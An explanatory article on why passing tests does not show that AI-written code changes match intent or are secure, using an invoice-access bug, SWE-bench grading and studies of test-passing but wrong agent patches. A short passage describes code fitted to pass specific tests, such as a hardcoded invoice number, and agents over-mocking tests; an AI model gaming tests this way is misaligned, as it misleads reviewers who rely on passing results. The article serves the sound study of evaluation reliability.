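# The limits of testing for AI systems: why passing tests does not show that a change matches intent or is secure

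## What does a passing test show?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with those it should give. Programmers test a program when they first write it and again whenever they change it, since fixing one thing can easily break another. Companies that develop AI models similarly test a new version before release by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring the answers.

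Tests matter more now that AI systems write so much code. A coding agent (an AI model that can read files, edit them and run commands) produces edits faster than people can read them. When programmers accept an edit they haven't read, it is usually because the tests passed. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes an "intent gap" between what people ask for in ordinary language and what the program precisely does. The gap is as old as software engineering, but Lahiri argues that AI-written code widens it enormously.

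Passing tests directly show only that the program gave results that satisfied the tests on the inputs somebody tried. Concluding that the change does what we wanted, and does it safely, requires several further assumptions, some of which can be false even when every test passes.

### An invoice, two tests and some vocabulary

Suppose a web shop asks a coding agent to let users download their own invoices. The agent adds this function, which runs whenever a signed-in user requests an invoice by its number:

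```python
def download_invoice(user, number):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    if invoice is None:
        return "not found"
    return invoice.pdf
```

A developer at the shop has written two tests for the feature, and the agent has not seen them. In the first, a customer, Ana, requests invoice 1041, which is hers, and should get the PDF. In the second, she requests invoice 9999, which doesn't exist, and should get "not found". Both tests pass. But the function never uses its `user` argument, so another customer, Ben, can sign in, request invoice 1041 and read Ana's invoice. He can collect everyone's invoices by requesting each number from 1 upwards.

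A *test* is an input together with a rule for judging the result, and a *test suite* is a set of tests. The input includes the state of the system, such as who has signed in and which invoices exist. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, the IEEE Computer Society's reference guide for software engineers, defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite range of possible executions. The *oracle* is whatever decides if a result is right. It can be an expected value (as in Ana's two tests), a reference program, or a person looking at the screen. The guide also distinguishes a fault, the flaw in the code, from a failure, the bad effect that shows up in use. The invoice function has its fault from the first day, but the failure comes when a customer first types someone else's number, which could be a year later.

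The *intent* is what the person who asked for the change wants, including the parts they never wrote down. The *specification* is the written part. *BeSpec* (2026), a paper on code generation, likewise distinguishes "true intent" from "written intent". In the invoice case, the specification is one sentence that includes the crucial word "own", but both the agent and the developer who wrote the tests missed it. Other parts of the intent were never written down. Perhaps Ana's bookkeeper should also be able to fetch her invoices, and perhaps a user who requests ten thousand invoice numbers in a row should be stopped.

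A *change* is an edit to a program, or an update to an AI model, that someone has to accept or reject. Programmers call such an edit to a program a patch. A *regression test* checks that behaviour which worked before the change still works after it, so the shop's older tests for signing in and paying are regression tests for the invoice feature. *Coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite executes. Ana's two tests execute every line of the new function and take both branches of its only `if`, so its coverage is 100%. A *plausible patch* is a code change that passes a given test suite, whether or not it is correct, so the agent's patch is plausible even though it is wrong.

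### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

Benchmarks for coding agents judge a change only by whether it passes the tests, whereas in ordinary software work a test run is one input to the decision. This makes benchmarks a good place to examine the inference from "passed" to "correct" on its own. Many of them follow the design of SWE-bench.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes, submitted for a project's maintainers to accept) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue, meaning a bug report or a feature request, and that also altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests without the fix and again with it, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. Grading goes like this:

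1. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository, which is the project's full code as it stood before the fix. It does not get the tests.
2. The agent edits the code and submits the edit as a patch.
3. The grading program takes a fresh copy of the repository, adds the tests from the original human fix, and applies the agent's patch on top.
4. It runs the tests and reads the result of each one from the log. A test with no result in the log counts as failed.
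5. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test now passes and every pass-to-pass test still passes.

The fail-to-pass tests check for the requested change, and the pass-to-pass tests are regression tests. Jimenez and colleagues report that the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. So in the typical task, all the evidence that the agent did what the issue asked for comes from one test.

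SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and that OpenAI removed every task in which any reviewer saw a serious problem. The review form covered two problems, unclear issues and tests that reject valid solutions. A reviewer who thought the tests were too easy to satisfy could only say so in a free comment field. The review therefore mostly checked whether the tasks were fair to the agent, and did much less to check whether the tests were strong.

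One of the tasks OpenAI presents as a good one shows how a patch could pass its test without fixing the underlying bug. `kernS`, a function in the algebra library SymPy that turns text into a formula, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The original fix came with one new line of testing, which checks that this exact text now gives the right formula. A reviewer gave the test the best possible mark, which seems fair because any real repair will pass it. But a patch that recognises that one string and still crashes on every similar one would pass too. OpenAI's announcement nonetheless says of a pass on the fail-to-pass tests that "this means the edit solves the issue". That is reasonable as a scoring convention, but it goes well beyond what the run has shown about the edit.

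Regression testing can also miss failures. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the grader runs only the test files that the original fix touched, not the project's whole suite. If the invoice patch had also broken password resets, and the tests for password resets were in another file, such a grader would still have recorded a success.

OpenAI itself has given up on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites tests that reject correct work and models that had seen the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, which uses the same style of grading, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

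### One failure against many passes

"Users can download their own invoices, and nobody else's" is a claim about every user and every invoice number. If Ben can download even one of Ana's invoices, the claim is false, no matter how many other tests pass. A passing test with Ana and invoice 1041 shows that the claim holds in that case, but by itself it doesn't guarantee that the claim holds in any other. More passing tests confirm more cases, but they prove the claim only if they cover every possible case.

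The best-known statement of this point comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never ..." His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each integer can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. The circuit needed some tens of microseconds for each, and Dijkstra calculated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

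At a billion multiplications a second, testing his circuit's full range today would take about seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2^128 pairs at the same rate would take around 10^22 years. The programs people want to test have also grown, and most take inputs far more complicated than a pair of integers.

Dijkstra insists that a multiplier must get every multiplication right, even though it will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones. People who use a multiplier want to think about "the product" and forget about the particular numbers, and they can only do that if all the products are correct. The shop is in the same position, since it can't know which customer will type which number.

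He also pointed out that if a program has N components, each correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is about p^N. With a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is about 37%, so a level of confidence that is acceptable for one function can be too low for a large system made of such functions. The formula assumes that faults in different components are independent, which they often aren't.

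The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists three cases in which testing can show that bugs are absent. If a function has only a few possible inputs, testing them all proves that it has no bugs. Tests also show whether the code is right for the inputs tested, and those may be the only inputs anyone cares about. For example, a calendar function that gives the right answer for every date within 10,000 years of today is good enough. Finally, testing can complete a proof. If someone can show that all the inputs in each class must behave alike, one test per class is enough.

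The invoice function nearly fits the first exception. Say the shop has 1,000 customers with ten invoices each. That makes 10 million pairs of a customer and an existing invoice, which a computer could easily test. In 10,000 of those pairs, the customer owns the invoice and the function works correctly. In the other 9,990,000, it returns someone else's invoice. The patch is wrong on 99.9% of the pairs, yet it passed both its tests because the developer chose the test inputs by imagining a customer using the feature as intended.

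Testing all 10 million pairs would expose the fault only with an oracle that has the right answer for each, so someone would have to write down the rule "the PDF if the user owns the invoice, otherwise not found". A developer who had thought of that rule would need only one more test, with Ben in it. Without the rule, a developer might take the expected results from the program's own output, as people often do when they generate tests in bulk, and all 10 million tests would pass. Testing every case leaves no untried inputs, but the expected answers can still be wrong.

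### From "it passed" to "it does what we wanted"

Testing every input is rarely possible, so people treat a pass as evidence about the inputs they didn't try. The strength of this evidence depends on five conditions. The tests must cover the behaviour that matters. The oracle, the means of deciding whether a result is correct, must be right. The harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results, must report accurately. The tests must be independent of the author of the change. Finally, the conditions of use, including any attackers, must resemble the test conditions.

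Ana's tests don't meet the first condition because none involves a second customer. Full coverage did not reveal this because coverage counts the lines that ran, and the code has no line comparing the user with the invoice's owner. Other blind spots have different causes, and some remain even in very large test suites.

An oracle that is too lenient accepts faulty changes, and one that is too strict rejects good ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example of the strict kind from the web framework Django. The issue was that a date field crashed when someone submitted a very large year. Under the benchmark's test, a repair fails unless it returns exactly the string "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI models compare issues with tests across SWE-bench Verified, and the models agreed on flagging 23% of the tasks for similar unstated requirements.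 The same pair flagged only 4% of tasks already known to be fair, so most of the 23% are probably real.

Strict tests make adding tests a less reliable remedy, even though they produce failures and the concern here is passes. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that, with a fixed set of patches, extra tests that must all pass can shrink the accepted group but not enlarge it. Whether the newly rejected patches were wrong depends on the oracle in the new tests.

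The source of an oracle's authority also matters. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) identifies seven sources, including a written specification, the existing implementation, a person's judgment on the spot, and whatever an AI model absorbed in training. Of these four, only a written specification leaves a description of the intended behaviour that someone else can inspect. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that each system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users may differ about what is right. Before a test can check what happens when Ana's bookkeeper requests invoice 1041, somebody at the shop has to decide whether "not found" is the right answer.

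Two audits described by Wu and colleagues suggest that the third condition matters in practice. The earlier one examined patches that automatic repair tools had produced. One of the programs under repair was the interpreter for the programming language PHP, and its test setup let the patched interpreter help judge its own tests. The later audit, of SWE-bench, found errors in the code that reads results out of the test logs. Correcting that code, without changing any test or patch, changed the verdict on 79 patches in the Verified set.

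Independence would not matter if the tests covered every case and the oracle were right. It matters because a pass has to serve as evidence about untested inputs, and it can't do that when the author has fitted the code to the tested ones. For example, a version of the invoice function could return the PDF of invoice 1041 when the number is 1041 and "not found" for everything else. It would pass both tests but be useless to every customer except Ana.

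An agent can fit its code to tests without reading them. Wu and colleagues count a test as visible if its pass-or-fail verdict helped to select the patch, even when the test itself stayed hidden. Training can have the same effect. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the task, for some of the Verified tasks. If an agent writes the tests itself, it may build the same misreading of the request into both the code and the tests.

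The last condition is about who supplies the inputs. In ordinary use, customers click on links to their own invoices, and the fault might cause no trouble for months. Attackers choose inputs where they expect a weakness. Ben changes the number for that reason, and once he has found a weakness, he can exploit it every time. Even a very large test suite that imitates typical customers perfectly can therefore provide almost no evidence that the system is secure against him.

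In the invoice case, three of the five conditions held: the oracle was right about both inputs, the harness worked, and the agent never saw the tests. The shop still exposed its customers' invoices to one another.

Wu and colleagues arrive at a similar list by a different road. They examined 33 studies and audits of how researchers judge patches, and drew from them a profile of five things to record whenever someone claims that a patch is correct. Here it is beside the five conditions, filled in for the invoice patch:

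| Dimension of the profile | What to record | Nearest condition | Entry for the invoice patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where the tests came from, and what the agent saw of them or their results | Independence from the author | A developer wrote two tests; the agent saw neither |
| Behavioural scope | Which behaviours and inputs the tests exercise | Tests reach what matters | A customer's own invoice and a missing one |
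| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results came from, and what they share with the patch | The oracle is right | The developer's reading of the request |
| Execution integrity | What ran, in which environment, with which errors or skips | The harness reports truthfully | Both tests ran to the end |
| Label adjudication | Who judged the patch against the requirement, and what stayed in dispute | None | Nobody did |

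The conditions are what must be true for a pass to mean what people take it to mean, and the profile is a record that readers can use to judge how far those conditions are met. Wu and colleagues state that the profile is not a score and that strength in one row doesn't automatically make up for weakness in another. They have not yet measured whether two people filling it in for the same patch would agree.

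Unlike the conditions, the row on adjudication separates a test result from a judgment about the requirement, which may never be reached. In one audit, researchers inspected 77 suspicious patches by hand and had to leave 51 undecided.

The profile has no row for the conditions of use. Input domains belong under behavioural scope, but none of the five rows requires a record of what an attacker might try, and Wu and colleagues exclude security benchmarks from their study except where these affect how to interpret a patch's validation. Someone could fill in the invoice patch's profile completely and honestly, as above, and still leave Ben out unless they had already thought of him.

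## How can a wrong change pass every test?

The invoice function passed its tests because the developer never thought of Ben's case. Other wrong changes pass because the fault is in a part of the result that the tests don't check, or because the expected result is itself wrong.

### Full coverage of a faulty function

Suppose the shop's product pages show the average customer rating, and this function calculates it:

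```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A developer tests a function that averages a product's ratings, using the list [2, 4] and expecting 3. The test passes and runs the function's only line, which has no branches, so line and branch coverage are both complete. But a new product has no ratings, so its list is empty, the function divides by zero, and the product's page crashes.

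A test that checks whether an averaging function returns 3 for the list [2, 4] would also pass if the function calculated the median or the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers, because both are also 3. An agent that wrote either of those by mistake would still pass the test with 100% coverage. Testing the list [2, 4, 9] would reveal the mistake, since its average is 5, its median is 4 and its midpoint is 5.5, but someone looking only at the coverage figure would see no reason to add that test.

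Tests in real projects have gaps like this too. For *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and examined patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. One patch was for Sphinx, a tool that produces documentation from Python code. In an expression such as A[1, 2], Python treats "1, 2" as a tuple, a fixed list that programmers often write in parentheses. Sphinx has to print the expression without the parentheses, and an agent's patch removed them from every tuple inside square brackets. That works for A[1, 2], but it turns A[()], where the tuple is empty, into A[], which isn't valid Python. The patch passed the original tests because none of them included an empty tuple.

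Even a test with the right input can miss a fault if it doesn't check the result. A test that calls `average([2, 4, 9])` without checking the answer will pass unless the function crashes. It would pass even if the function returned the median, and it adds as much to coverage as a test that does check the answer. In practice, the missing check is often harder to spot. For example, a test might check that the product page loads without checking the rating on it.

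Yu and colleagues' results suggest that unexecuted lines are the smaller part of the problem. Their first batch of AI-written tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests aimed at relevant lines the batch had missed raised the number only to 198. Adding tests designed to catch deliberately wrong patches brought it to 251. The increase to 198 may have been small because the first batch had already run most of the relevant lines, but in that case many of the faults it missed were in code it had run.

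### Features that fail only in combination

Another patch in the same collection was for Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes. When Pylint starts, it removes the current folder from the list of places where Python looks for code, if Python added it automatically. The agent's patch calculated the folder's position in the list, but got it wrong when a custom entry came first and the PYTHONPATH setting also ended with a colon. The folder was then in second place but the patch checked third, and no test caught the error because none combined the two conditions.

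Testers usually can't try every combination of a program's options. If a program has 20 on/off options, 20 tests are enough to switch on each one by itself, but there are 190 pairs of options and about a million ways to set all 20. Testers therefore have to guess which options might affect each other.

On July 19, 2024, an update to a widely used security product crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to several problems. The component that validated updates worked with 21 input values, but the component that interpreted them on customers' computers received only 20. The interpreter also had an older fault that let it read past the end of its data. Neither problem had caused trouble before, because the tests and the first updates had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the software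 didn't need to read a 21st value (The Hacker News, 2024). The July update was the first to put a specific criterion there, and computers crashed when the interpreter tried to read the missing value.

### The Django password

A small change to Django shows how several blind spots can combine. Django has a command that opens psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. Bowring requested the change in *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, suggesting that Django start psql with Python's `subprocess.run` function and pass the database password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program passes to another when starting it.

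`subprocess.run` accepts only text in environment variables, so the developer who made the original change converted the password to text first. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches by coding agents that left out this conversion but still passed the benchmark's original tests. If a site's owner has entered the password as the number 123456, without quotation marks, these patches make the command crash.

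Django's test file for this command contains five tests. Three use the passwords "somepassword", "some:password" and "sésame", one has no password, and one covers keyboard interruptions. Whoever wrote them had thought about awkward characters, such as the colon and the accent, but every password is text.

The tests also never start psql. Each one replaces `subprocess.run` with a stand-in. In the password tests, the stand-in only records the password and reports success. It accepts any value, including a number, which the real function would reject.

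Adding a test with the password 123456 might not have helped. In the existing tests, the expected password is always identical to the one in the settings. A developer who followed that pattern would set the expected password to the number 123456. The 25 patches would pass this test, and the original fix, which produces the text "123456", would fail it. To write a test that catches the fault, the developer would already need to know that the password must be text.

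It's debatable whether the 25 patches are wrong. Bowring never mentions numeric passwords, and one could reasonably tell the site's owner to add the quotation marks. Yu and colleagues count the patches as wrong because `subprocess.run` requires text and the original fix makes sure it receives text.

### When the test environment differs from the real one

Programmers call a stand-in like Django's a mock. They use mocks for databases, payment services and anything else that would make a test slow or unpredictable. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) points out that passing a test with a mock is only reassuring if the mock behaves like the real component, and the real component may change later. Suppose the tests for the invoice function use a mock of `find_invoice` that returns `None` when an invoice doesn't exist. If someone then changes the real `find_invoice`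 to raise an error instead, the tests will still pass, but customers who mistype an invoice number will see a crash.

Hora and Robbes found that coding agents add mocks more often than other contributors. They examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 across 2,168 software projects. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that touched tests, compared with 26% for everyone else. In projects with more agent activity, the figures were 36% and 28%, so differences between projects may explain a little of the gap. They detected mocks by their names in the code and didn't check whether the mocks matched the real components, so the study doesn't show how many of these tests are misleading.

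Stored data and configuration can differ as well. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on an outage of its cloud services in June 2025. On May 29, Google added new checks to the system that enforces usage quotas, releasing them one region at a time. The faulty code never ran during this release, because only a particular kind of policy change could trigger it. That policy change came two weeks later, on June 12. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, it contained blank fields by mistake, and the new code crashed when it tried to use the missing data.

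Failures that depend on timing are harder to reproduce. Suppose the shop offers vouchers that work once. Its code checks that a voucher is unused, grants the discount, and then marks the voucher as used. A test that tries the same voucher twice in a row will pass, because the second attempt is rejected. But if two requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, the code can check both before marking the voucher as used, and the customer gets the discount twice. Tests that send one request at a time can never produce this failure, and even those that send two at once may produce it only occasionally.

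### Side effects that no test observes

Suppose the shop decides to show the median rating after all. An agent writes a function that sorts the list of ratings and always returns the correct median, so every test that checks the returned number passes. But Python's `sort` method rearranges the original list instead of making a sorted copy. The page also displays the individual ratings, which used to appear newest first and now appear from lowest to highest. Even testing the function on every possible list wouldn't reveal this if the tests checked only the returned number.

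*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of how testers decide whether results are right, defines a program's observable response broadly enough to include the state of the database afterwards, the time the program took and the power it consumed. Tests usually examine a tiny part of this. If the invoice function also saved a copy of each PDF in a public folder, Ana's test would still pass, because it only checks that she gets her invoice.

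### Wrong expected values and the oracle problem

A developer who confuses the average with the median might write a test that expects `average([2, 4, 9])` to return 4. A correct function would fail this test, while one that returns the median would pass. An agent told to make all the tests pass might then replace correct code with faulty code.

Regression tests carry a similar risk. Barr and colleagues note that these tests depend on the previous version being right about whatever is supposed to stay the same. If that version had an unnoticed bug, a test based on its output will reject any change that fixes the bug.

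An oracle can be too lenient or too strict, and Barr and colleagues express the corresponding requirements in logic. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts a behaviour a, and let G(a) mean that the behaviour really is right:

- The oracle is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is right.
- The oracle is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is right.

A pass can be trusted only if the test is sound, and a failure only if the test is complete. Both properties are defined by comparison with G, which is always correct, but Barr and colleagues say that nobody can know G's results except in the most trivial cases.

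For many programs, even a good approximation of G takes a lot of work to produce, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker described an extreme form of it, the case of programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know. Suppose the shop wants software that finds the shortest delivery route for a van with 60 parcels. It's easy to check that a proposed route visits every address, but much harder to check that no other route is shorter, because there are more than 10^81 possible delivery orders.

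Barr and colleagues survey several easier substitutes, but each can miss faults. One is to write a second version of the program independently and compare the results, although both versions may contain the same misunderstanding. Another is to check a relation that must hold between results. For example, a program that calculates e^x should give results for 0.3 and −0.3 that multiply to 1. This check doesn't require knowing either value, but a program that calculated 2^x by mistake would also pass. The easiest substitute is to watch for crashes, which requires no knowledge of what the program is for. It would catch the averaging function's failure on an empty list but would miss a function that returned the median instead of the mean.

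When none of these is good enough, a person has to judge the output, which is slow and unreliable. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment with Daikon, a tool that watches a program run and proposes rules that the program seems to follow. When people sorted the correct rules from the incorrect ones, they misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

### A wrong program or a wrong specification

More tests help most when the specification is right and the program violates it, as with the Sphinx patch. The expression that Sphinx prints should mean the same in Python as the one it read, and a computer can check this for any expression. A developer could generate thousands of varied expressions and would have a good chance of including A[()]. But the new tests must vary in the right way, since a thousand more two-number tuples wouldn't have exposed the fault.

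More tests help much less when the specification is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to "show the average rating on each product page" and assumes that ratings flagged as spam won't count. The agent averages all the ratings, and a tester working from the same request does the same to get the expected result. The test will pass for one product or ten thousand, because the program and the tests are both based on a request that left out the owner's requirement to exclude spam.

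The error in the invoice function would have been easier to catch, because the request contained the word "own". A second tester who read the request more carefully could have written the missing test.

The Django request contains no such word. Even a thousand more tests written from Bowring's description would probably all have used text passwords. Yu and colleagues could find the fault because they compared the patches with the original developer's fix, which included a conversion to text. People who ask an agent for a new feature don't have a finished version to compare against. If the request leaves something out, they will learn about it only from someone who knows more than the request contains, such as the shop's owner or a customer who complains that spam is dragging down a rating.

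## How often do AI-written changes pass their tests and still fail the request?

Several research groups have estimated what share of the AI-written patches that pass their tests on SWE-bench Verified are still wrong, and their estimates range from about a tenth to about half. The estimates differ mainly because the groups judged the patches in different ways. One group asked the projects' maintainers, another wrote stronger tests, and a third compared each patch with the original developer's fix.

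### Before coding agents

Earlier tools for automated program repair made small edits to a faulty program, ran its tests after each edit, and kept an edit if every test passed. In 2015, Qi, Long and colleagues re-ran patches that such tools had produced. According to the summary in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), most of the patches that passed every test had the same effect as deleting the functionality in question. Deletion passes whenever the tests check only that something bad no longer happens. If the shop's product page crashes for products without ratings, and the only test checks that the page loads, then a patch that removes ratings from the whole site will pass.

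In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues gave repair tools one set of tests and judged their patches with another set that the tools never saw. Some patches passed the first set and failed the second, which programmers call overfitting. Wu and colleagues note that stronger tests during repair were associated with better results on the held-out tests, and that novice human programmers also overfitted.

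In this older work, only a small share of plausible patches were correct. Martinez and colleagues inspected 84 plausible patches for bugs in Java programs and judged 11 of them correct. A later collection of 1,988 plausible patches from a tool called PraPR contained 83 correct ones. But these tools searched for anything that would pass the tests, whereas a coding agent on SWE-bench can't see the tests that will grade it. Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier findings may therefore not apply to coding agents, so the proportion had to be measured again.

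### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide in practice whether to accept a change, from three of the SWE-bench projects. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

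The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. They didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written it. METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader, but they couldn't run the project's tests themselves. For the main analysis, METR sent them only patches that had passed the grader, and counted every patch that failed as one they would have rejected.

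METR also included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejected patches were close. Reviewers differ about the last details, and without this baseline, all of that disagreement would have looked like failures by the AI models.

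To correct for it, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' scores from the maintainers were 34.9 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests before this adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it.

The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says that roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged, even after allowing for noise, but on these averages the adjusted share is nearer two-fifths.

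The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap is real, but its size is approximate, and it varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the higher standards are the project's or the reviewer's.

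Many of these rejections had nothing to do with failing the request. The maintainers gave a main reason for each one:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch causes failures elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, say, or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two are functional failures, and the mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. The next model, Claude Opus 4, barely raised the share of patches that the maintainers accepted, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did. The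 24.2 points therefore measure the gap between passing the tests and being ready to merge, which depends on more than whether the code does what the issue asked.

In everyday projects, a rejected pull request also doesn't necessarily mean that the coding agent failed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of coding agents' rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

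METR lists several limits of its study. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after reading the reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and says it has not found a limit to what the models can do. It also told the maintainers not to mark patches down for lacking tests, which favours the models.

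METR also did not study any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but that trend was only weakly significant and largely disappeared when METR included only the models that had been the best of their time. The trend is therefore not a sound basis for concluding that the gap is wider or narrower for the models of late 2026.

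### What stronger tests reject

Having maintainers review patches is expensive, and maintainers disagree with each other. Tests are cheaper and give the same result each time, so Yu and colleagues tried to make it harder for incorrect patches to pass the benchmark's tests. They used GPT-5 to write extra tests in two stages, and these tests exposed the faulty Sphinx, Pylint and Django patches.

In the first stage, the model read the issue, the original fix and the existing tests, and wrote more tests for unusual cases. It then rewrote any test that seemed to depend on incidental details of the original fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Another program traced which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model wrote tests for any of those lines that no test had run.

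The second stage was a form of mutation testing, in which testers plant faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. The model made subtly wrong versions of the original fix that still passed the original tests. Three AI judges voted on whether each version was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved differently from the fix. The model added a test to catch any wrong version that passed the new tests, and loosened any test that a harmless version failed.

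Yu and colleagues then ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the strengthened ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The researchers examined 100 of the failed patches by hand and found that 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

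They repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score far lower. The average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so harder tasks evidently don't have stronger tests.

This method can reject correct patches, because the new tests come from the original fix and a correct patch can differ from it. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details peculiar to the original fix. They corrected those tests before arriving at the figure of 2,184. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total, so the result doesn't depend on the corrections.

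### Different, wrong or undecidable

Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They treated whether a patch differs from the original fix and whether it is wrong as separate questions.

They began by running each project's whole test suite, which the benchmark's grader doesn't do. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the original fix passes. This result is hard to dispute because the tests belong to the projects and existed before anyone questioned the patches. These failures are also the easiest problem to fix, since a team that runs its full suite before merging would catch all 68.

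A tool called PatchDiff is designed to find subtler faults. It gives a language model both the agent's patch and the original fix, and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It then runs the test 20 times on each version to discard tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%.

The researchers inspected 77 of these 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

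One of the 22 patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the point had none. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This fixed ordinary points, as the issue asked, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to reject. Half of the 22 patches similarly met the request but broke something else. Another six fixed the problem for only some inputs.

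One undecided patch was for the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when a user tried to save certain figures for later use. The agent's patch saves the figure without its canvas, the object that displays it, and leaves the canvas empty when the user loads the figure again. The original fix makes the canvas available after loading. The only request in the issue is for the crash to stop, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the project that showed which behaviour its users need.

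If the 77 are typical of all 260, about 11% of the 877 passing patches are definitely wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by a little over six points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable; if all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Wu and colleagues prefer to cite only the raw counts, because the estimate depends on how well the sample represents the rest.

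Running the full test suite would also have caught 11 of the 22 wrong patches. By the same calculation, about 5% of the patches that pass the whole suite are definitely wrong, and nobody could judge about another 21% from the issue and the code. For a team that already runs all its tests, the undecided patches are the larger part of the problem.

### Did the issue ask for it?

The same doubt applies to the 2,184 patches that the strengthened tests rejected. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) needed right and wrong patches for an experiment on AI reviewers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They took 90 Django patches labelled by the tests of Yu and colleagues, which had rejected 60 and accepted 30, and rechecked every label against written rules.

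They changed eight of the 60 from wrong to correct. In seven cases, the failing test checked a detail that the issue doesn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth, the test didn't work. They also changed three of the 30 from correct to wrong because, although each patch had passed the strengthened tests, they could name an input that the original fix handles and the patch doesn't.

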